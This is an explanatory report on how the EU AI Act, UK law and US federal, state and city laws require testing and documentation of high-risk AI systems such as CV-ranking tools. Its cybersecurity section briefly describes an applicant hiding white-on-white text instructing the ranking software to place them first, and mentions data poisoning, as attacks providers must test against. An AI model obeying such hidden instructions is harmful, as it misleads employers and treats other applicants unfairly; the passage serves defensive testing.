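# Mandatory evaluation of high-risk AI systems in the EU, the UK and the US

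## How the law comes to require an AI evaluation

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of how the system behaves or how it is likely to affect people. Developers often run evaluations voluntarily to find faults or compare versions. A mandatory evaluation is one that the law requires. Legislators have mostly reserved this requirement for systems that can seriously harm people, such as software that shortlists job applicants or reads medical scans.

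The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act, whose main testing duties start in December 2027. The United Kingdom and the United States federal government have no such statute, though some US states and cities have passed their own laws. In both countries, much of the pressure to test comes from older laws on discrimination, privacy and product safety.

### What an evaluation involves

A performance test measures how well a system does its job. Suppose a hospital wants software that spots lung cancer on chest scans. The tester runs it on 1,000 scans with diagnoses that doctors have already confirmed, of which 100 show cancer. If the software flags 92 of the 100 cancers and 45 of the 900 healthy scans, it catches 92% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. The developers must not have used these scans to build the software, since it may do well on familiar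 examples but badly on new ones. EU law includes the same precaution. The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the law's definition of "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale. It also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a good score on adult scans doesn't show that the software works for children.

A bias test compares outcomes across groups. Suppose an employer's software shortlists 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. Dividing the lower selection rate (30%) by the higher (40%) gives an impact ratio of 0.75. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing which applicants would have been good at the job, but this also limits what it can prove. A ratio of 0.75 is a reason to find out why the rates differ, though it doesn't show whether the difference is justified.

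An impact assessment is a written document that may contain no measurements. Before a bank scores loan applicants with a new system, for example, its staff write down whom the system will score, how it could harm them, what the bank will do to prevent that and who can correct a mistake. The AI Act will require something similar. As Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities that use high-risk systems, and organisations that use them to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must first assess the effects on fundamental rights.

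Which organisation has to do the work depends on its role. Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A software company that sells a shortlisting tool is a provider, and the supermarket chain that sorts applications with it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. A deployer can become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, as the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out. US state laws usually use "developer" instead of "provider". UK statutes use neither pair of terms and refer instead to employers, service providers or, in data-protection law, the "controller" that decides why and how to process personal data.

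The split matters to a tester because the provider can inspect and change the software but doesn't see the supermarket's applicants, while the supermarket sees them but often can't look inside the software. A tool that treated men and women alike in the provider's test may not do so with one employer's applicants, so a law that puts the whole duty on one side leaves part of the evaluation undone.

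### Four legal routes

**Product-safety law** requires a test before sale. This requirement has long applied to lifts and pacemakers, and medical-device law in the EU, the UK and the US already applies it to diagnostic software. The AI Act extends it to systems that are not physical products. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

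The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the steps a provider will have to follow. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, adopts measures against them and tests the system. Some testing must happen before the system reaches the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has already defined. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, such as missing no more than 5% of cancers. If providers set these limits after seeing the results, they could choose ones that the product happens to meet. Risk management continues for as long as the system is in use, which partly answers the objection that a test before sale can't anticipate everything deployers will do.

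**Anti-discrimination law** can make testing prudent even where it doesn't require it. The Equality Act 2010 in Great Britain and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in the United States impose no general duty on a private employer to test software, but they make certain results unlawful, including those of a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. US lawyers call this disparate impact, and lawyers in the UK and the EU call it indirect discrimination. The employer with the ratio of 0.75 may have to defend it in court. If nobody at the company has calculated the figure, the company may first learn it from the claimant's statistician.

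The strength of that incentive depends on how likely someone is to sue or investigate. Rejected applicants often don't know that software played a part. Testing can also create evidence against the employer that commissioned it, which gives a cautious employer a reason not to test. Liability can still encourage testing, but both problems suggest that liability alone will produce less of it than a direct requirement would.

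**Data-protection law** requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. This duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version the UK kept after leaving the EU. If the risk stays high despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead. The duty depends on the use of personal data, whether or not AI is involved, so it covers a recruitment tool but not a system that predicts turbine failures from vibration readings. The law prescribes no particular accuracy or bias test, but an organisation would probably need some numbers to assess seriously the risk of rejecting job applicants unfairly.

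**Disclosure law** requires an organisation to publish what an audit found. The standard example is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools must obtain an independent bias audit and post a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and fully comply, but still face a discrimination claim based on that figure. Disclosure therefore relies on others, such as applicants, journalists and lawyers, to act on the audits, and achieves little if they don't read them.

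One recruitment tool can fall under several of these routes at once, and they interact. A bias test may need data on ethnicity or health, which is tightly restricted under data-protection law. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, but only where the use is strictly necessary. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Commission had wanted to relax that condition. Evidence produced for one route can also be used in another. Under Article 77, as worded in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain AI Act documentation when they need it for their work.

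### Testing, passing and liability

This section distinguishes three legal burdens because news reports often describe a law as "requiring bias testing" when it does something weaker or stronger.

- A **duty to test** obliges someone to carry out an evaluation, and usually to record or publish it, whatever the result. Local Law 144 is a duty of this kind.
- A **duty to pass** forbids the sale or use of a system that falls short of some standard. A test result is then evidence that the organisation has met the standard.
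- **Liability that makes testing wise** attaches to the harm. An organisation that never tested has broken no rule by that omission, but it may have to pay for a discriminatory result that a test would have caught.

Someone checking compliance for a New York audit mainly checks the auditor's independence, the date and the published summary. If the law requires the system to pass an evaluation, they also need the threshold, proof of when the provider set it, and the results against it. If the law only imposes liability, no particular document has to exist, and the lack of one matters only when somebody brings a claim.

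Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be tested and must pass, but unusually, the provider chooses the pass mark, which must suit the system's purpose. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no figure for accuracy or bias. How demanding the duty is will depend on how willing authorities are to reject a provider's choice, and there is no record to judge by because the duty does not yet apply.

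Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that drops this requirement, according to the law firm Goodwin in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as concentrating on transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. Discrimination remains unlawful in Colorado, so companies there still have good reason to test their systems, but they will not face a general requirement to write impact assessments.

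### How each place makes its rules

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without a national statute. Enforcement is less uniform, because national authorities do most of the supervision and each state sets its own penalty rules within the Act's limits. The Act also leaves EU data-protection law in force, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

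The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products under EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and its preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as the reasons. The EU adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but that can't be right because the regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

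In the UK, existing regulators apply existing statutes to AI, each within its own field. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among those fields. The government has conceded that this framework may not always be enough, but it wants international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It may gain a narrower power sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October 2026 it proposed a clause in the bill that, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

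In the US, federal agencies apply federal statutes sector by sector. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles job discrimination. States and cities add their own rules, which federal law can override (preempt). The Trump administration has tried to clear away state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that federal law already preempts some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither measure is a statute. A company that stopped complying with a state law because of either measure would take a considerable risk.

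The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would not block state rules for deployers, so a requirement like New York's that employers obtain audits would probably survive under the current wording. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place as well.

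The table gives the position on 6 December 2026 for the main laws and proposals above.

| Place | Law or proposal | Effect on evaluation | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Duty to test and to pass | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU | AI Act: AI in products under EU safety law | Duty to test and to pass | Enacted; applies from 2 August 2028 |
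| EU and UK | GDPR and UK GDPR | Duty to assess high-risk processing in advance | In force |
| EU | Equality directives, through national laws | Liability | In force |
| Great Britain | Equality Act 2010 | Liability; public bodies must also consider equality when they act | In force |
| UK | Clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government power to inspect and test | Proposed in October 2026 |
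| UK | Dedicated AI statute | None yet | Government is putting international agreement first |
| EU, UK and US | Medical-device laws | Evidence of safety and performance before sale, depending on the device's risk | In force |
| US | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Liability | In force |
| New York City | Local Law 144 | Duty to test and publish | In force |
| Colorado | ADMT law (SB 26-189) | Transparency and documentation; no general impact assessment | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it |
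| US | FTC policy statement | Would treat some state AI laws as preempted | Proposed on 1 July 2026 |
| US | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Would limit new state duties on developers | Proposed; sponsors are revising it |

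## Deciding whether a system is covered and who must test it

Before any testing, someone has to determine whether a law covers the software and which organisation is responsible for testing it. The answers for the same product can differ between cities.

A hypothetical firm makes a CV-ranking tool and sells it to three private employers, in Paris, London and New York. The tool compares each CV with the job description and with the CVs of people the employer has hired. It scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and lists them in order. A typical vacancy attracts 500 applicants. The recruiter opens the top 50 CVs, can move anyone up or down the list, and chooses whom to interview. Nobody opens the other 450. The firm first sold the tool in the EU in 2025 and plans to replace the tool's ranking model in 2028.

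### Intended purpose in the EU

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The CV tool is an AI system because it learned its scoring from past hires. A rule written by a recruiter to reject everyone without a driving licence probably isn't one.

Classification then depends on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers classify their systems before selling them, and because the classification depends on how they present the product, they have a reason to describe it narrowly.

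Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's purpose.

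The Act required the European Commission to issue these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. It then consulted until 23 July, a month longer than it first planned. Secure Privacy, a privacy-software vendor, says in its article *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the final version is due by the end of 2026. Even that version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, and advises providers who depart from it to keep a written record of their reasons.

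### AI in regulated products

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Article 6(1) applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. A conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it.

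The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 because, according to its preamble, the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience, improves efficiency or optimises performance does not qualify unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

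Lift software that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that chooses the floor where an empty lift waits is not, provided that a fault only makes people wait longer. This condition narrows the exclusion, so a manufacturer that wants to use it needs evidence of what happens when the software fails.

A product can meet the third-party condition and be high-risk even if no outside body ever examines it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests to support a law. Manufacturers keep that choice when the product contains high-risk AI. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the draft guidelines' reading of this condition as expansive and predicts that it will bring in substantially more systems. However, the 2026 amendments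 exclude products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The CV tool is not part of a regulated product, so its status depends on Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

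- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only specific uses within each of these areas, so a system used in one of them isn't necessarily high-risk. For example, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude an airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, but include one that also checks the face against a criminal database.

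Recruitment and selection are on the list, and the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool almost identical to the one in Paris. The tool in the example scores and ranks candidates, and recruiters can override it. The Commission still classifies it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The draft guidelines give the general rule that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so adding a reviewer doesn't take the system off the list.

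### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
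- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent marking by a teacher, and does not replace or influence the earlier judgement without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official needs to decide a benefits claim.

Human involvement may help to show that the software's own task is minor, but the European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision.

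The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. Scoring how well an applicant suits a job is profiling, so the firm can't claim the exemption for its tool. Splitting the tool into one module that extracts skills and another that ranks applicants wouldn't help, because the Commission would assess the combined system. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work together.

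The European Commission exempts some simpler recruitment tools, such as software that schedules interviews or organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. But it treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. The difference between the searchable database and the shortlisting tool is small, because a search function that puts the best matches first is close to a ranking. A provider whose database orders results this way would be safer treating it as high-risk or removing the ordering.

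A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. Under the draft guidelines, the document should cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- why it falls within Annex III
- which exemption condition applies, and why
- why the system does not profile people

A provider could easily make a mistake here, as the Commission's own examples show. The page describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

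The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National authorities can ask for the document and reclassify the system if they disagree. An employer buying recruitment software can also check the register, and the Commission encourages doing so. These rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

### Systems already on sale

Many tools in use when the high-risk duties start to apply will fall outside them. Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the EU market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the Commission wrote them before the Omnibus became law. The preamble to the Omnibus describes the exemption as covering systems sold before the relevant provisions apply, which suggests cut-offs of 2 December 2027 for Annex III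 uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model in the EU. If the firm never changed its tool, an employer that bought it in 2029 would still get an exempt system, because the firm began selling it in 2025. Replacing the ranking model in 2028 would almost certainly be a significant change, and from then on the firm would have to carry out the full set of tests. Smaller updates are harder to judge, because the preamble sets no threshold for "significant" and refers to individual "units", a term that fits physical products such as lifts better than online software that its maker adjusts every few weeks.

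Under this rule, firms do not have to revisit finished products, but it also benefits those that release a system before the deadline and then do not change it. An untested older model could stay on sale for years alongside newer ones that have passed testing.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If the firm also marketed its tool to French ministries, that deadline would apply.

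### When a deployer becomes the provider

In Paris, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer, so the firm is responsible for most of the testing. Article 25 lists two ways, besides rebranding, that the employer could become the provider.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the Paris employer retrained the tool on its own hiring records, it could become the provider, unless the original provider had planned for customers to do this.

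The other is a new purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk, which an employer could introduce without realising. If the Paris employer replaced the tool with a general-purpose chatbot set up to rank CVs, it could take on the duties of a company that develops recruitment software, including the duty to test the chatbot.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the wording the European Union adopted in 2026, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". It can avoid this duty entirely by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

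The chatbot's maker could therefore leave the employer with the duty to test but no right under this provision to the access that testing requires. But the maker can't rely on its terms alone, because under the draft guidelines, if its advertising shows the chatbot screening applicants, recruitment is part of the intended purpose and the maker is itself the provider of a high-risk system. An employer should read the terms and keep a copy of the marketing before using a general chatbot to screen applicants.

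A similar problem arises if the CV firm builds its tool on another company's model. The two companies must then agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide.

### How human review affects coverage

Whether some US laws apply depends much more on how an employer uses the software. If the New York employer also recruits in Denver and Los Angeles, it has to compare the wording of several laws. The table compares them with the EU and British rules.

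| Law | What brings a tool within it | Can human review take the CV tool outside? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Intended use for recruitment or selection | No | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado ADMT law | Tool must "materially influence" a consequential decision | Probably not, if the reviewer relies on the ranking | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it |
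| New York City Local Law 144 | Tool must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making | Yes, if the score carries little enough weight | In force |
| California privacy regulations | Tool must "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Yes, if the review is genuine | In force; businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the ADMT rules |
| California employment regulations | Tool makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one | No | In force |
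| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | No software trigger; covers the employer's conduct | No | In force |

In **Colorado**, software can "influence" a decision that a person makes, so on an ordinary reading, having a human reviewer does not take the tool outside the law. The word "materially" excludes trivial effects, but a ranking that determines which 50 of 500 CVs a recruiter opens is more than trivial. The Commission interprets almost the same phrase in the EU exemption to mean an effect on the substance of the decision, but its interpretation has no authority in Colorado.

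**New York City's** implementing rules narrow its similarly broad phrase, "substantially assist or replace", to three situations: the employer relies on the score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. If recruiters read all 500 CVs and gave the score a weight of 20%, with 40% each for experience and a skills test, the law would not apply. In the New York employer's actual process, the ranking alone eliminates 450 applicants, so the law almost certainly applies. The employer must then obtain the audit, even though the firm made the tool.

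**California's** privacy regulations cover technology whose output a business uses to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading the CVs doesn't count as involved.

The tool may fall outside this definition for the 50 applicants whose CVs the recruiter studies, but it falls inside for the other 450 because nobody reviews their applications. California's separate employment regulations also cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, so the quality of the review does not affect coverage under those rules.

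Laws can reasonably take human review into account, because a software error is less likely to determine the outcome if people really make the decision. Without such a limit, a law could cover every sortable spreadsheet. But a recruiter with 500 CVs and one afternoon is likely to follow the ranking, whatever the written procedure. The tool's logs are useful for checking a claim that the New York or California privacy rules don't apply, particularly the records of how many CVs recruiters opened and how often they changed the order. The vendor can't determine whether its customers need an audit, because two employers can use identical software and the requirement may apply to only one of them.

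### Coverage in the UK

British law has no category of high-risk AI, so coverage depends on who uses the tool and for what. The Equality Act applies to the London company because it is choosing whom to employ, whether software or managers sort the CVs. Data-protection law makes the employer, as the controller, mainly responsible for assessing the risks of using applicants' data. A local council using the same tool would also have to consider how its decisions affect equality, under the public sector equality duty.

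Human review has a more limited effect in the UK than in New York or California. UK data-protection law requires extra safeguards for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so an employer may not need them if a person genuinely reviews the decision. The employer may still have to assess the risks in advance, and it is still liable if the ranking discriminates unlawfully. The firm that built the tool has no general statutory duty to test it for bias, so a London employer that wants test results from the firm should ask for them in the contract.

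## Testing and documenting a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

When the CV firm replaces its ranking model in 2028, the tool will lose its exemption as an older system. The firm will then have to identify the new model's risks, test it and write up the results before selling it in the EU, and monitor it afterwards. None of these duties applies before December 2027. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act shows that the 2026 amendments changed the start dates and some of the paperwork but kept the testing requirements largely the same.

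### Risks and thresholds

Under Article 9, the provider first identifies what could go wrong. The new model might rank women lower because most past hires were men, or misread CVs with an unusual layout. An employer might also misuse the tool, for example to choose which staff to make redundant. The provider also has to consider the effect on under-18s and other vulnerable groups, which matters if supermarkets use the tool to hire school-leavers.

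The Act requires the firm to first reduce these risks through the software's design, as far as is technically feasible, for example by no longer comparing applicants with past hires. The firm can then add controls for the risks that remain, such as an alert when a shortlist contains far fewer women than the pool of applicants. It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual isn't enough if the firm could have fixed the problem in the software. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it doesn't make the firm responsible when an employer advertises a job only where few women will see it.

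The firm then needs a test and a pass mark. Suppose experienced recruiters read 2,000 old applications and mark the 200 people they would interview. The firm could require the tool to place at least 170 of them in its own top 200, a rate of 85%. It could also require an impact ratio of at least 0.9 between the rates at which women and men reach the top 200. The firm must set these thresholds before the test, but it chooses the figures, the metrics and the number of applications.

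Fixing thresholds in advance is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because providers test throughout development and will know roughly how the model scores by the time they write down the official threshold. A provider whose model scores 87% in informal trials could then set the threshold at 85%. Article 9 also doesn't specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later.

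### Data and the examination for bias

Article 10 sets quality rules for the data used to train, tune and test a model. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system. A firm that trained a hiring model on job applications to German factories would need evidence that the model works for office jobs in Paris. If developers built a system from experts' rules instead of training it, only the test data must meet these standards.

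The provider must also write down what it assumes the data measure. The CV tool treats past hiring as a sign of suitability, but a hiring record shows only that a manager chose someone. If managers favoured men, the model can learn to do the same and still score well on an accuracy test that uses data from the same records.

Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The Act emphasises feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs. Suppose recruiters open only the 50 CVs that a system ranks highest, so all new hires come from those 50. If the firm trains its next model on those hires, the training data won't show how well the applicants that the old model ranked low would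 have performed.

The Act doesn't specify which groups to compare, which metric to use or how large a difference is tolerable. A firm that compares men with women, and younger with older applicants, could miss a problem that affects only older women. Point (f) also concerns the data, but a balanced data set can still produce a biased model, so the firm has to examine the rankings as well. Article 4a allows providers to use special category data, such as ethnicity, for this work under strict conditions.

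### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. A robust system copes with errors and unexpected conditions. To test this, the firm could submit the same CV in two file formats, then with a few typing errors, and check that the CV's rank barely changes.

Cybersecurity testing checks whether a system can withstand deliberate interference. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white page telling the software to rank them first. The threats listed in the Act include inputs designed to make a model err and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the training data, but the provider has to decide which attacks to try and how often one may succeed. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendments that a system can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules by meeting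 those of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, so some providers can rely on work they have done under that law.

The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks (shared tests for comparing systems) and common ways to measure accuracy, but Article 15 doesn't require providers to use them.

### Testing in real conditions before sale

Old CVs can't show how recruiters will react to a ranking. Article 60 lets a provider try out an unfinished high-risk system in real conditions. It originally covered only Annex III uses, and the 2026 amendments extended it to products such as lifts and medical devices. The main conditions are:

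- The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which can object, and registers the test.
- The test lasts no more than six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent. They can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it, and can ask the provider to delete their data.
- People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's output.

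These conditions are awkward for recruitment. Once an employer has filled a job, it can't easily reverse a rejection. The employer could let recruiters choose as usual while the tool ranks applicants in the background, but then it would learn nothing about how recruiters use the ranking. Requiring consent can also distort the results. If applicants who fear discrimination are more likely to refuse, the test will miss some of the people who are most important to include.

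Police systems can be tested without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Such a test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police or provider must delete those people's data afterwards.

The EU did not postpone Article 60, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 60a, added in 2026, covers products that the AI Act mostly leaves to other safety laws, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery. Before testing can begin under Article 60a, a member state must adopt its own framework and notify the Commission. Article 60's condition about reversing outputs doesn't apply, presumably because a car's braking can't be undone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission briefed national governments in November 2026 on frameworks for testing autonomous vehicles.

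### What the provider must tell its customers

Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the CV tool reached 85% accuracy on office jobs but the firm never tested it on warehouse jobs, an employer recruiting for a warehouse needs to know that.

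The provider has to give results for particular groups "when appropriate", but the Act doesn't explain when that is. These results seem clearly relevant for a tool that ranks people, but an employer who wants them would be wise to require them in the contract.

For most Annex III systems, the provider must also upload the instructions to the EU's public database. Rejected applicants and journalists will be able to look up the declared accuracy without asking the provider or the employer. Instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are exempt.

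Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, stop it, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act doesn't expressly require a test of whether they succeed. A firm using a hiring system could test this by planting obvious errors in a ranking of applicants and counting how many the recruiters correct.

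### The technical file

The firm must complete its technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the data used for testing and their main characteristics
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and why the performance metrics suit the system
- the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups
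- any trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider chose to meet the Act's requirements
- test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible

The signature makes an identifiable person answerable for each report. Because the Act asks for "all" test reports, a firm that wrote ten can't file only the best one. But the Act doesn't define a test report, and a developer's quick trial may never produce one. The Act also doesn't expressly require a signature on the document that sets the thresholds. A careful provider would sign and date that document as well, since it otherwise has little proof that it set the thresholds before testing.

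The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. Unlike the instructions for use, this documentation isn't public.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for repeating this work reliably. The system must cover data handling, changes to the software, tests before, during and after development, and the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The provider decides how often to test. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules that already bind them, but they still need the AI Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incidents.

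### Monitoring and incident reports

Once the tool is on sale, Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as customers use it. Some of this data comes from the automatic event logs that Article 12 requires of high-risk systems. Employers hold much of the other evidence, such as whom they interviewed and hired. They must monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the firm, but the Act doesn't require them to calculate selection rates by sex or ethnicity. Unless its contracts provide for this, the firm may never find out that its model treats groups differently in use.

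The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems may therefore have as little as three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

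- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. It is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

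The provider must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This goes against the habits of software companies, which tend to fix a fault first and study it afterwards. A firm should keep a copy of the faulty version.

These deadlines suit sudden failures better than discrimination. A ranking tool that unlawfully disadvantages older applicants could well cause a reportable breach, but the breach might develop over months, with no single event from which to count the deadline. A low impact ratio doesn't prove a breach, and a court may take years to decide whether one occurred. The Act doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before the provider counts as aware.

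Both articles fall outside the chapter that the EU postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect only when the postponed duties do.

### Who sets the pass mark

A single minimum accuracy would make little sense for all the systems the Act covers. Missing 5% of cancers and misjudging 5% of job applicants do different kinds of harm. Even within medicine, more false alarms are acceptable in a tool that sends patients for a second scan than in one that sends them for surgery. A fixed figure would also become outdated. Article 8 ties the requirements to the state of the art, so an error rate that is acceptable in 2028 may not be in 2032.

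One objection to these rules is that providers choose their own tests. For most Annex III uses, they also carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A provider in a hurry can choose a metric that makes its system look better than it is. For example, if 50 of 1,000 applicants have a disability, a tool could misjudge all 50 and still be 95% accurate overall.

The technical file is a partial answer, since the provider must justify its metrics and report accuracy for particular groups, but it helps only if someone competent reads it. Three campaign groups made a similar complaint about the EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs more capacity to check them.

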